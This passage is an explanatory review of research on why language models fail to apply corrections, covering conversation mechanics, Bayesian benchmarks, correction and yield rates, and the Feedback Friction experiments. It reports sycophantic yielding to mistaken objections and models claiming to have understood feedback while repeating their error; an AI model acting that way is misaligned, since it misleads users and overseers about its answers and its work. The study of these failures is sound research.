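# When language models do not follow corrections and new information in later turns

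## What happens when a user corrects a language model

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Users often have to correct the assistants by pointing out a mistake, changing a request, or adding information the model did not have. In many cases the correction works, but sometimes the model acknowledges the correction and then produces an answer that still follows the earlier mistake.

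*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an everyday example of such a failure. A user asks an assistant to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review", which could mean several kinds of meeting. The model assumes it is a board meeting and writes about strategy, with clear requests and an upbeat tone. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting at which engineers work out why something failed, and that it has to account for a rollout that went wrong. The next draft includes root causes and remedies, but it still reads like a board memo. It presents the failure as a lesson learned, is vague about operational details, and is written to impress readers who need a diagnosis.

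Users often correct language models in some way. *PersonaForge* (2026), which describes a system that simulates users of AI agents, reports that users explicitly signalled an error in 38.7% of real multi-turn sessions. The paper identified these signals using a list of correcting phrases.

### The text that the model receives

Each message in a conversation is a turn, whether the user or the model wrote it, and the earlier turns make up the conversation history. The model receives this history again, as text, every time it answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, so the developer's program normally sends the full history with each request. The developer can also write earlier "assistant" turns that Claude never produced. OpenAI can store a conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have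 to resend it, but it still bills all the earlier text in a chain of responses as input to the new answer, according to its *Conversation state* guide.

Software then joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, usually with markers that show who wrote each message. The model continues that sequence. *Chat templates*, a technical guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, says that all language models work by continuing a sequence of tokens, whether or not they were trained for chat.

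The model has no separate record of accepted facts from which a user could delete an error. In the memo case, the input consists of the original request, a complete draft for a board, the user's correction, and a marker that opens the next turn. The wrong draft is probably the longest of these, and both it and the correction affect the model's next response.

A truth maintenance system, an AI technique from the 1970s, tracks which assumptions support each conclusion, so that when an assumption is withdrawn the program can find all the conclusions that depend on it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) compares a formal procedure of this sort with a language model. The formal procedure excludes the withdrawn premise and recalculates what follows from the rest. The language model still has the premise in its input, along with its own previous answer. It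 has to work out from an instruction in ordinary language which items no longer count and then reassess the others, and nothing in how it works guarantees that it will do so.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that further complicates correction. A transformer computes an internal state for each token from that token and the ones before it. A correction therefore cannot change the states already computed for the mistaken text, and later tokens can still draw on those states.

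Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether a plainly corrected statement still affects a model's predictions. Ding gave each model a text that put a meeting on Thursday, corrected the day to Monday, and then began a sentence confirming the day. Ding then compared the probabilities of the two days as the next word. In a control text, a dinner was on Thursday instead, so the word appeared just as often. In eight of nine models, the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were roughly two to ten times those in the control, so the withdrawn day still had some influence. (In the ninth, a small Qwen model, the odds were lower than in the control.) An effect of this size may not change the answer a user sees, because "Monday" may still be far more likely. But it supports Ding's conclusion that adding a correction is less effective than removing the text it corrects. The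 method requires access to exact probabilities and internal states, so Ding tested only open models, all with at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### What training and reasoning add

A model also states things that are not in the conversation, such as the capital of France or what a board memo usually looks like. These come from its parametric knowledge, which it acquired in training and stores in its parameters. Anthropic's *Context windows*, another guide for developers, similarly compares the text in front of the model to a "working memory", separate from its training data. A user's correction may therefore conflict with something earlier in the conversation, with parametric knowledge, or with both. In Ding's experiment, both days came from the conversation, so parametric knowledge did not favor either one.

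Further training shapes how a model responds to being told that it is wrong. A base model, which has had only its first round of training, simply continues text. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests and replies so that it learns to carry out requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model may learn to use corrections well if the scores reward solving problems, but it may learn to agree with the user if they reward pleasing people.

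Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, text in which the model works through a problem before its final answer. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes long traces that can include checking, backtracking and self-correction. A model can use the trace to work out what a correction changes, but it can also repeat the assumption the user corrected.

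Products differ in whether they keep earlier reasoning traces in the input. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, shows a conversation in which the messages carry over from step to step but the reasoning does not. On some models, OpenAI now also lets developers carry over the available reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic keeps earlier traces by default on its recent models and strips them on older ones. Two assistants can therefore receive the same correction with different amounts of the old reasoning still in their input.

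### Three kinds of correction

Here, a correction means any later message in which the user says an answer is wrong, changes the task, or supplies a fact that should change the answer.

An *error signal* tells the model that its answer is wrong, and may also identify the problem or explain how to fix it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model plant errors in good answers and write feedback at each of these three levels of detail. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing its final condition, so it deletes every account. A user who writes only "that's wrong" leaves the model to find the error, while "this deletes everybody" identifies the problem and a request to restore the condition largely provides the fix. The level of detail matters because a model that fails after the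 vaguest feedback may simply be unable to find the error. According to a summary of earlier research in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once they know where it is.

When a user gives a *clarified or changed instruction*, the model's earlier answer may have been sensible at the time. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) sorts real conversations into four common patterns and calls this one refinement. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping sum in which four bags cost $300 and the user then suggests buying two instead. The answer is $150 if the user goes ahead with the change, but still $300 if the user decides against it. The conversation contains both quantities either way, so the model has to keep track of which one the user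 settled on.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions first by who gave them. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the rule for instructions of equal authority, which is that explicit ones come before implicit ones and later ones before earlier ones. If a user asks for four bags and then changes the number to two, the model should therefore use two. But a user's instruction does not override one from the application's developer just because it came later.

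A *new fact* changes the answer without changing the request. Suppose the engineer adds that the fault began an hour before the rollout. The memo's purpose stays the same, but the model must replace its explanation of the failure. Parametric knowledge is most likely to interfere when the user supplies a new fact, for example that a company has just replaced its chief executive, and the model's training data predate the change.

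Real messages mix these kinds. In one sentence, the user with the memo clarifies an instruction (write for a postmortem) and supplies a fact (the rollout failed). A model could use the fact but fail to follow the instruction, which is close to what happens in the example.

### Three ways to fail

The simplest failure is to *ignore* the correction. The user explains about the postmortem, and the model returns the board memo with a few words changed. This is annoying, but the user can see it immediately.

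A model can also *acknowledge the correction and not carry it out*. For example, its reply may agree that a postmortem needs a different approach, then give a draft that uses the old one. The model generates both the agreement and the draft as text, so agreeing doesn't guarantee that the draft will change. A test that checked only for an apology or a restatement of the user's point would count this reply as a success.

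The third failure is to *apply the correction in one place without updating the parts that depend on it*. In the memo example, the model includes the root causes and remedies the user wanted, but the tone, emphasis and level of detail still suit a board. Traces of a withdrawn assumption that remain in an answer are its residue. A reader may tolerate some residue in prose or edit it out, but it can be worse in a computer program, such as when the model accepts a new requirement but keeps a function whose inputs and outputs suit the old one.

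Lin and colleagues describe the difference as one between patching an answer and rebuilding it. Patching is often right, since a misspelt name is no reason to rewrite an entire report. But it can be hard to tell how much of the answer a correction affects. A truth maintenance system could look this up in its list of dependencies, whereas a language model has to infer it from the conversation, where its previous draft is easy to copy.

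A model can also treat something the user mentioned earlier as a current requirement, even though the user has since rejected or replaced it. Chen and colleagues call this "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion. In the shopping problem, for example, a model might calculate with two bags after the user has dropped that idea.

### Forgetting is a different fault

A user who sees any of these failures will probably conclude that the model forgot, and sometimes that is literally true. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The largest windows for Claude hold a million tokens, about the length of several novels. When conversations get long, some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first, and Anthropic offers developers a feature that replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. If the correction was in a dropped message or is missing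 from the summary, the model cannot act on it.

In the memo example, the correction is short, clear and one turn old, and it has not been lost. Lin and colleagues distinguish forgetting, where the relevant message is missing from the model's input, from failure to revise, where the message is present but the old interpretation still shapes the answer. Repeating a lost message puts it back in the input, but repeating one that is already there may not help. A larger context window helps only with forgetting.

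In long conversations, it is harder to tell whether a model has lost a message or failed to use it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, so a message can be present and still have little effect. *PersonaForge* found that context loss was the most frequent target of the corrections it counted, at about 7,000 compared with 2,100 for a wrong approach, but a user who writes "I already told you that" may be describing either fault.

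In an older analysis, Kwan and colleagues examined 200 answers from five of the better models of the time, choosing those whose scores had dropped most compared with the same request in a single message. In 99 of them the model had not followed an earlier instruction, and in 96 it had been misled by errors already in the conversation. The other five had been graded incorrectly. Even in the 99 cases, the model probably still had the instruction available, because the longest input in the test was about 2,600 words and should have fitted in the context window. The proportions are weak evidence about current models, since these were the worst cases from models that developers have long since replaced, but the analysis does show that a model can go wrong in a conversation even when it has all the necessary text.

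### Why acceptance alone is not the aim

Training a model to accept every correction would be easy but unwise, because users are sometimes wrong. An engineer may misremember when a fault began, or a student may insist that a correct sum is incorrect. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, made it excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that this behavior went against OpenAI's own specification, and that the company named an extra reward signal drawn from user feedback among the changes it had made. Researchers therefore need to measure both the correction rate, which is the share of wrong answers that a model fixes after a valid correction, and the yield rate, which is the share of right answers that it abandons after a mistaken one.

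A user's correction can be valid and still leave the right answer unchanged. Park and colleagues gave ten open models a simple rule: choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. In one case, candidate B has both priority and the highest score. If the user then withdraws B's priority, B is still the right choice because of the score. The models were always right before the withdrawal. Afterwards, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer had to change, but in only 46.7% of those where it had to stay the same. When the models first wrote out brief reasoning, they were right in 74.5% of the cases where the answer had to stay the same. In some of the remaining errors, the model seemed to treat a candidate who had lost priority as no longer eligible.

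## How the response to a correction is measured

Researchers need a standard to judge whether a model gave a correction too much or too little weight. For error signals and new facts, that standard is Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

### Bayes' rule as the standard

Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and its user objects to 90% of wrong answers but also to 20% of right ones. Of 1,000 answers like this, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The user objects to 180 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones, so 180 of the 270 answers that draw an objection are right. One objection therefore lowers the probability that the answer is right from 90% to about 67%. If a second person with the same habits independently checks those 270 answers, they object to 36 of the right ones and 81 of the wrong ones. Of the 117 answers that both people object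 to, 36 are right, or about 31%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The chance of an objection is 0.2 if the answer is right and 0.9 if it is wrong, so each objection multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.2/0.9. The odds start at 9 to 1, then fall to 2 to 1 after the first objection and 4 to 9 after the second.

It can be rational for a model to keep its answer after the first objection and change it after the second, though this may look stubborn and then weak. Suppose the second objection lowers the probability that the original answer is correct to 31%. If the question has only two possible answers, the other one is now the better guess. If it has four, the other three share the remaining 69%, so the original answer may still be the most likely unless the objectors name an alternative.

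The second objection counts in full only if it is independent of the first. A user who repeats "that's wrong" may have added no new evidence, in which case the probability should stay at 67%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, warns that simple multiplication over-counts evidence that is not independent, and weakens each factor to compensate. Persistence might still be some evidence, since a user who insists may have checked, but it is probably weaker evidence than a second opinion.

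In a real conversation, nobody tells the model how often the user objects to right answers. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a simple case to show why this matters. Suppose someone says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time. A listener who thinks this source is right with probability *r*, and otherwise uninformative, should expect heads with probability 0.8*r* + (1 − *r*)/2, which is 80% if the source is always right and 65% if it is right half the time. Similarly, without some assumption about the user's reliability, there is no correct amount by which "I think it's B" should change the model's confidence.

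When the user changes an instruction, however, the model has no reason to weigh it against other evidence, because the user decides what the task is. The uncertainty is about what the user meant. Lin and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to this uncertainty: while a request is ambiguous, several readings should keep a fair share of the probability, and once the user clarifies it, the probability of the reading the user ruled out should fall almost to zero.

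Another test based on Bayes' rule doesn't require an estimate of how reliable the evidence is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that independent pieces of evidence should lead to the same belief whether they arrive one by one or all together. Models that judged simulated court cases in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) failed this test. Their probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong early evidence, an order effect that Bayes' rule does not permit.

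### Models compared with the standard

An experiment can supply the missing reliability figure by telling the model how accurate the source of the correction is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city and measured their confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. They then told the models which answer a second, fictitious model had chosen and gave its accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%. A model that is 75% sure and receives contrary advice from a source that is 70% accurate should end up about 56% sure.

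Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule called for when the advice opposed its first answer, but only 1.1 times as much when the advice agreed. If its confidence was below about 77%, the model usually switched even after advice with 50% accuracy, which is worthless in a choice between two options. The researchers hid the model's first answer from it here. When the model could see that answer, it still overweighted opposing advice by a factor of two, after the researchers adjusted for the extra confidence it gained from seeing the answer.

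Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked each of six models for four estimates: how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred, how likely that evidence would be if it did not, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. They put the first three estimates into Bayes' rule and compared the result with the fourth. This method needs no answer key, so it works even for moral questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' typical error ranged from about 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. The test measures only whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, so a model can do well even if all of them are badly wrong.

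Atwell and colleagues also separated the effect of hearing any opinion from the effect of hearing the user's, by attributing the same prediction first to a named third person and then to the user. GPT-4o mini made about four fifths of its total shift in response to the third person. Llama 3.2 3B moved slightly away from the third person's view and strongly towards the user's. Without the third person, both shifts would have looked like deference to the user. The user's opinion could also reduce a model's error, when the model had been giving the evidence too little weight and the opinion pushed it in the right direction.

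*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracked models' beliefs over a whole conversation. Models saw 100 coin flips, one per turn, and after each flip the researchers measured the probability the model gave to heads on the next. If nothing is known about the coin beforehand, the correct probability after *t* flips with *h* heads is (*h* + 1)/(*t* + 2), so seven heads in ten flips gives 67%. Among seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the smaller ones often stayed too close to 50% and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Both may still favor the correct side of the coin, so a test that records only the final prediction can miss the error.

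All these comparisons depend on measuring the model's belief before the correction, and that measurement is unreliable. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Atwell and colleagues found that the average error rose from 0.31 to 0.43 when they asked each model how often it would give an answer in ten attempts, instead of asking for a probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that if a model reports 100% at the start, supporting evidence cannot raise its confidence. Under Bayes' rule, opposing evidence should not lower it either, so a model that reports 100% and then lowers its confidence has at least misreported its belief. Findings about the direction of an error, or about the difference between two conditions, are therefore more reliable than exact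 ratios such as 2.6.

### Right and mistaken corrections

Many experiments use a two-by-two design instead of probabilities. The model's first answer is either right or wrong, and so is the user's correction. The correction rate is measured when the answer is wrong and the correction is right, and the yield rate when the answer is right and the correction is wrong. In the third condition, the user wants to replace a wrong answer with another wrong one. In the fourth, the answer is right and the user's message is true but doesn't change which answer is right, as in the withdrawn-priority cases of Park and colleagues.

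In an example with 100 answers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The user accurately corrects the wrong ones and mistakenly disputes the right ones. Model A responds selectively, model B accepts every objection, and model C never changes its answer.

| Model | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers given up | Correction rate | Yield rate | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 75% | 25% | 75 |
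| B | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| C | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% | 60 |

The correction rate alone ranks B first, although B ends with fewer right answers than it started with, and the yield rate alone ranks C first. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early experiment on challenging models' answers, acknowledges that a model that never changed its answer would get the best score on its measure. The final column can't replace the two rates, because it depends on how often users are mistaken. If users corrected only wrong answers, B would finish with 100 right and A with 90.

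Real models resemble all three. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, compared ten models on 600 four-option questions. SmolLM3-3B adopted every option the user suggested, so its correction rate and yield rate were both 100%. GPT-4o mini gave up only 3.9% of its right answers but repaired only 31.6% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o did best on the difference between the two rates, with 79.9% and 8.3%. (The small models had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first, which may have made them more compliant than they would be in ordinary use.)

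Nee and colleagues advise against reporting only the difference between the share of wrong answers a model fixes and the share of right answers it loses. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same on this measure, at 52 and 54 points. But the Claude model fixed nearly all its wrong answers and lost almost half its right ones, whereas the Gemini model fixed 59% and lost under 5%. A user whose corrections are often wrong would be better off with the Gemini model.

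The two rates also cover different questions, since a model's wrong answers tend to be on the questions it finds harder. For this reason, *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) reports them separately. The difference in questions also makes models harder to compare. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95% of the questions right at the start, so its correction rate is based on only about 80 trials, probably on the hardest questions in the set.

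*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also uses a different kind of message in each case. When the model's first answer is right, the user only names a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" When it is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its right answers when challenged and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after seeing the note, while Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1% and corrected 53.7%. In the test by Nee and colleagues, good and bad suggestions look alike, so the model has to use its own knowledge to tell them apart. In the test by Ma, Zou and colleagues, a model can do well by accepting the notes and ignoring the users' challenges, and its score would not fall if it also believed false notes.

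Ma and colleagues argue for scoring both failures because training against one often made the other worse. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) makes the same recommendation after comparing how often current models adopt suggestions. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus's low rate with users was therefore partly a general tendency not to change its answer, which can be mistaken for good judgement.

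Shapira and colleagues also object to judging a change by whether the new answer is right. A model does not have the answer key, so they would judge the change by the support available at the time. In the opening example, a model that keeps all 270 disputed answers after one objection has 180 right, while one that abandons them all has at most 90 right. The first model does better, but its correction rate is zero. A low correction rate is therefore weak evidence of a fault when the user has said only "that's wrong", and much stronger evidence when the user has explained the error clearly.

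### Controls

Models sometimes change an answer without any correction, because their output varies from run to run and because a request to answer again may prompt them to reconsider. Repeating the second turn without the correction controls for this. If 8 of model A's 40 wrong answers become right in this control, the net effect of the correction is 22 repairs, or 55%, rather than the 75% in the table.

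Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. When a short note named the right option, 80.2% of the wrong answers became right, but 21.4% became right without a note, so the net effect was about 59 percentage points. When the note was mistaken, 27.6% of right answers became wrong, compared with 5.2% without a note.

The control has to match the test in everything except the correction. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, keep the question, the first answer and the request to answer again, and delete only the line where the user pushes back. A new attempt from scratch would not be a suitable control, because a model is less likely to give a different answer when it can see its earlier one. Ni's replay experiment isolates this effect. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without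 any pushback.

A fresh-start baseline tests whether the model could have done the task in the first place. The model gets all the information at once, with no earlier attempts in view. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user reveals over several turns. One instruction is an arithmetic problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes and wants 60. The paper uses two versions of the baseline, one with the original wording and one with all the pieces listed in a single message. It includes the list version because splitting an instruction also rewords it. If a model solves both single-message versions but fails in the conversation, neither the difficulty of the problem nor the rewording can explain the failure.

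Samanta and colleagues made a similar comparison, presenting their coin flips either over many turns or in one message. The format could visibly change the smaller models' beliefs, so it accounted for some of their deviation from Bayes' rule. The difference between formats was smaller in larger models, but their calibration errors remained.

Researchers also need to estimate the best attainable score, which may be below 100%. They can do this by giving the model the corrected information from the start of a new conversation. If model A solves only 34 of the 40 questions this way, its 30 repairs should be compared with 34, not 40. Experiments with accurate feedback use a similar estimate, called target accuracy. Errors in the answer key lower the attainable score further. Ni had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 827 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used test, and it disputed 11.2% of the answers in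 the key. Some of those disputes may be mistaken, but a model that rejects a "correct" correction on one of these questions could well be right.

### What to score

The final answer is the easiest thing to score, and a program can do it when the questions are multiple-choice. But the answer doesn't show how the model reached it, and when the user names the right option, a model can answer correctly by copying it. Missing answers are also a problem. Ni's model left runs unfinished more often under the strongest advice than under any other, so leaving those runs out would have biased the comparison. Ni calculated each result twice more, counting the unfinished runs first against the effect and then for it.

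The working a model shows can distinguish rechecking from mere agreement, a difference that a simple count of changed answers misses. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang counted a reply as recalculating if it contained at least three intermediate values. Under most of the polite objections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed such work in 70 to 91% of replies, compared with 15% when nobody objected, and the great majority of these replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often changed its answer with no visible work. In one transcript, it announced a recalculation, showed none, and replaced its correct answer with a wrong one.

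Researchers can check whether a model's reasoning trace uses the correction. Full Knowledge Entailment is one score for this in experiments that supply new facts. But the final answer can still contradict the reasoning. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) includes traces that argue for one conclusion and then give the opposite answer on the final line. Researchers who scored only the trace would count these as successes, while the answer alone would not show that the model had worked out the right one.

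Memos and programs rarely have a single right answer, so Lin and colleagues score residue. They measure task success separately because an answer can be free of residue and still be poor, for instance when a postmortem has the right tone but blames the wrong component. Verbal acknowledgement is the weakest measure because it shows at most that the model has registered the message.

A single run can also mislead. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, drew 20 answers to each question. If a model caves in on a fifth of its attempts, its most probable reply is still to keep its original answer, so a test that uses only that reply will find no caving. Repeated runs also let Laban and Hayashi separate aptitude, which is performance in the better runs, from unreliability, which is the gap between the better and worse runs. A small gap alone does not show success, because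 a model that ignores every correction has no gap at all.

### Scripts, simulated users and model judges

Researchers usually write the corrections in advance or have another model play the user. Scripted corrections make tests repeatable, but small differences in their wording can produce the measured effect. Gupta and colleagues audited SycEval, a benchmark that had found more caving when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. In the two weakest forms of objection, only the early version named an alternative answer. When Gupta and colleagues added that answer to the late version, the late objection produced more caving in three of five tests. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question raised caving by 19 points in one small Qwen model and lowered it by 8 in another, on the same 36 questions.

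A single script also does not show which models yield most in general. Huang and Zhang tested leading models on moral judgements with two kinds of pushback: the user either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the answer without offering an alternative. Across ten models, the rankings from the two kinds were almost unrelated. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion and by only 5 under a mild challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points under the stated opinion and 22 under the challenge.

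A simulated user can adapt to what the model says, but it may leak information or leave some out. Laban and Hayashi used GPT-4o mini to play the user, classify the replies and extract the answers. They checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors in fewer than 5%, with fewer than 2% putting the tested model at a disadvantage. Those rates are too low to account for a large drop in performance. A bigger limitation is that the simulated user always supplies everything needed and never strays from the subject, so Laban and Hayashi think their results understate the problem in real use. That is plausible, though real users, unlike the simulated one, can also abandon a bad conversation and start again.

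Models often write the other test materials too. Atwell and colleagues had a GPT-5 model invent evidence for moral and conversational scenarios. Two human annotators rated 92% of the moral evidence they checked as high quality, but only 77% of the conversational evidence. A model that barely reacts to irrelevant or ambiguous evidence may be behaving sensibly.

When the output is free text, another model usually judges it. Gupta and colleagues compared their judge with four people on 48 responses. The judge's agreement with the majority of the four was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly above the average of 0.63 between the people. This supports using the judge, but the 0.63 shows that people disagree about whether a model has given in. Lin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge residue and also tested it, so any leniency towards its own style could have affected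 the comparison with the other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that matches option letters avoids these problems, but it cannot assess qualities of free text, such as whether a postmortem still reads like a board memo.

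## Experiments with accurate feedback on wrong answers

If a model fails to fix a wrong answer, the feedback may have been poor, or the model may have failed to use it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out poor feedback by giving the feedback generator the correct answer. The models they tested improved a lot with this feedback, but stopped improving before they reached the score it should have made possible.

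### The set-up

A model called the solver answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model receives the question, the solver's attempts and the correct answer, plus a worked solution where the dataset has one. It writes feedback that explains the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver then tries again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its input. In the paper's example, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 and then loses 2 more. The solver subtracts 23 to get 35, but then subtracts the 2 from 58 and answers 56. The feedback is that the 2 should be subtracted from 35, and the solver's next answer is 33.

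A filter replaces the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appears in the feedback. It also hides the partial products in five-digit multiplication, since the solver could otherwise just add them up.

Jiang and colleagues used nine tasks. Two were sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students), two were sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), and three were sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU, the harder MMLU Pro, and GPQA, which covers advanced science). The last two were five-digit multiplication in decimal and in hexadecimal (base 16). They had three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks, and ran Claude both with and without "extended thinking", a long reasoning trace.

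The feedback came in three grades:

- *Binary feedback* consists only of a statement that the answer is wrong.
- *Self-generated feedback* comes from the solver itself, which sees the correct answer while it writes the feedback.
- *Strong-model feedback* comes from GPT-4.1 mini, which sees the same information.

More detailed feedback helped. With binary feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 47% on AIME and 86% on GPQA. With feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, it reached 73% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA.

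*Target accuracy* is the score an ideal solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback. It can be below 100% because even a feedback model that knows the answer sometimes explains the mistake wrongly.

The procedure stops as soon as an answer is right, so accuracy can only rise. The experiment therefore measures the correction rate but not the yield rate, which makes vague feedback in particular look better than it is. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports on a chemistry model that was told "wrong" after every answer, right or not. It corrected about 6% of its wrong answers and gave up 22 to 32% of its right ones, depending on the stage of training. More specific feedback can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In a pilot in *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), automatic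 comments on a model's arithmetic led it to correct 5 of 76 wrong answers and change 3 of 124 right answers to wrong ones. A version with far fewer comments made no right answers wrong but corrected only one wrong answer.

### Where accuracy levels off

With feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 percentage points below target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gap there is about five to seven problems. Both Claude versions became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model got above 20% on hexadecimal multiplication.

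Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, read the two Claude versions' failed conversations on four tasks and classify why each question stayed unsolved. The table gives the share it attributed to feedback resistance, meaning that the solver failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
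| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

Two people also labelled a sample of 50 errors from each task, and o4-mini's labels agreed with theirs 96% of the time.

Most of the other failures came from faulty feedback. It caused 25 to 31% of the failures on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, where the feedback model saw only the correct answer and had to work out the explanation itself. On AIME and GPQA, which come with worked solutions, it caused 0 to 14%. In one legal question, the feedback repeatedly described an insurer's duty to pay as dependent on the customer paying premiums on time, but the correct answer was based on the duty being independent.

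Jiang and colleagues then tried to stop two of the Llama models from repeating answers. They first raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, by 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied but seldom more accurate. Next, they also drew 25 answers per round, discarded any the solver had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. This rejection method improved accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, though it still fell short of the target. It works partly because the program reliably excludes answers that have already failed, which the solver does not do on its own.

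### Claiming to understand

Jiang and colleagues also asked the solver models whether they understood the feedback and whether they had updated their view of the problem. The models said yes more than 95% of the time, including when the next attempt repeated the error.

One problem is to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout first answered 1/4, on the assumption that these points form a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. The feedback explained that the boundaries are the perpendicular bisectors of the lines from the centre to the corners, and usually run at an angle. Scout wrote that its understanding had changed and correctly described the bisectors. Its second attempt mentioned them again, but then described the region as a square and gave the answer 1/4 again.

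The correct answer is 1/2, because each bisector cuts one quarter of the rectangle into two equal parts. The feedback did not include that step. Scout may have understood why its first method was wrong but been unable to find a better one. The example is good evidence that a model's "yes" does not predict a correct answer, but weaker evidence that the model was unwilling to change.

### The reversal on confidence

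In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Jiang and colleagues measured the solver's confidence by the average probability of the tokens in its first answer. On multiplication, this measure predicted neither the final accuracy nor the amount of improvement, and on other tasks it predicted improvement poorly. They ruled out confidence as a cause. In the final version, published at the NeurIPS conference, they measured confidence differently and concluded instead that confident answers resist correction.

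The new measure is semantic entropy. Researchers draw several answers to the same question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, which counts as high confidence. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is about 0.69.

The two measures can easily disagree. "Paris" and "The city is Paris" are different strings of tokens but the same answer. In a long multiplication, each token can have a probability close to 1 even though repeated runs end in different products. Token probabilities also varied little on some tasks. For Llama 4 Scout on GPQA, the chart covers only 0.91 to 0.99, which makes a relationship hard to detect.

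To compare confident and unconfident answers fairly, Jiang and colleagues used the improvement rate:

(final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy).

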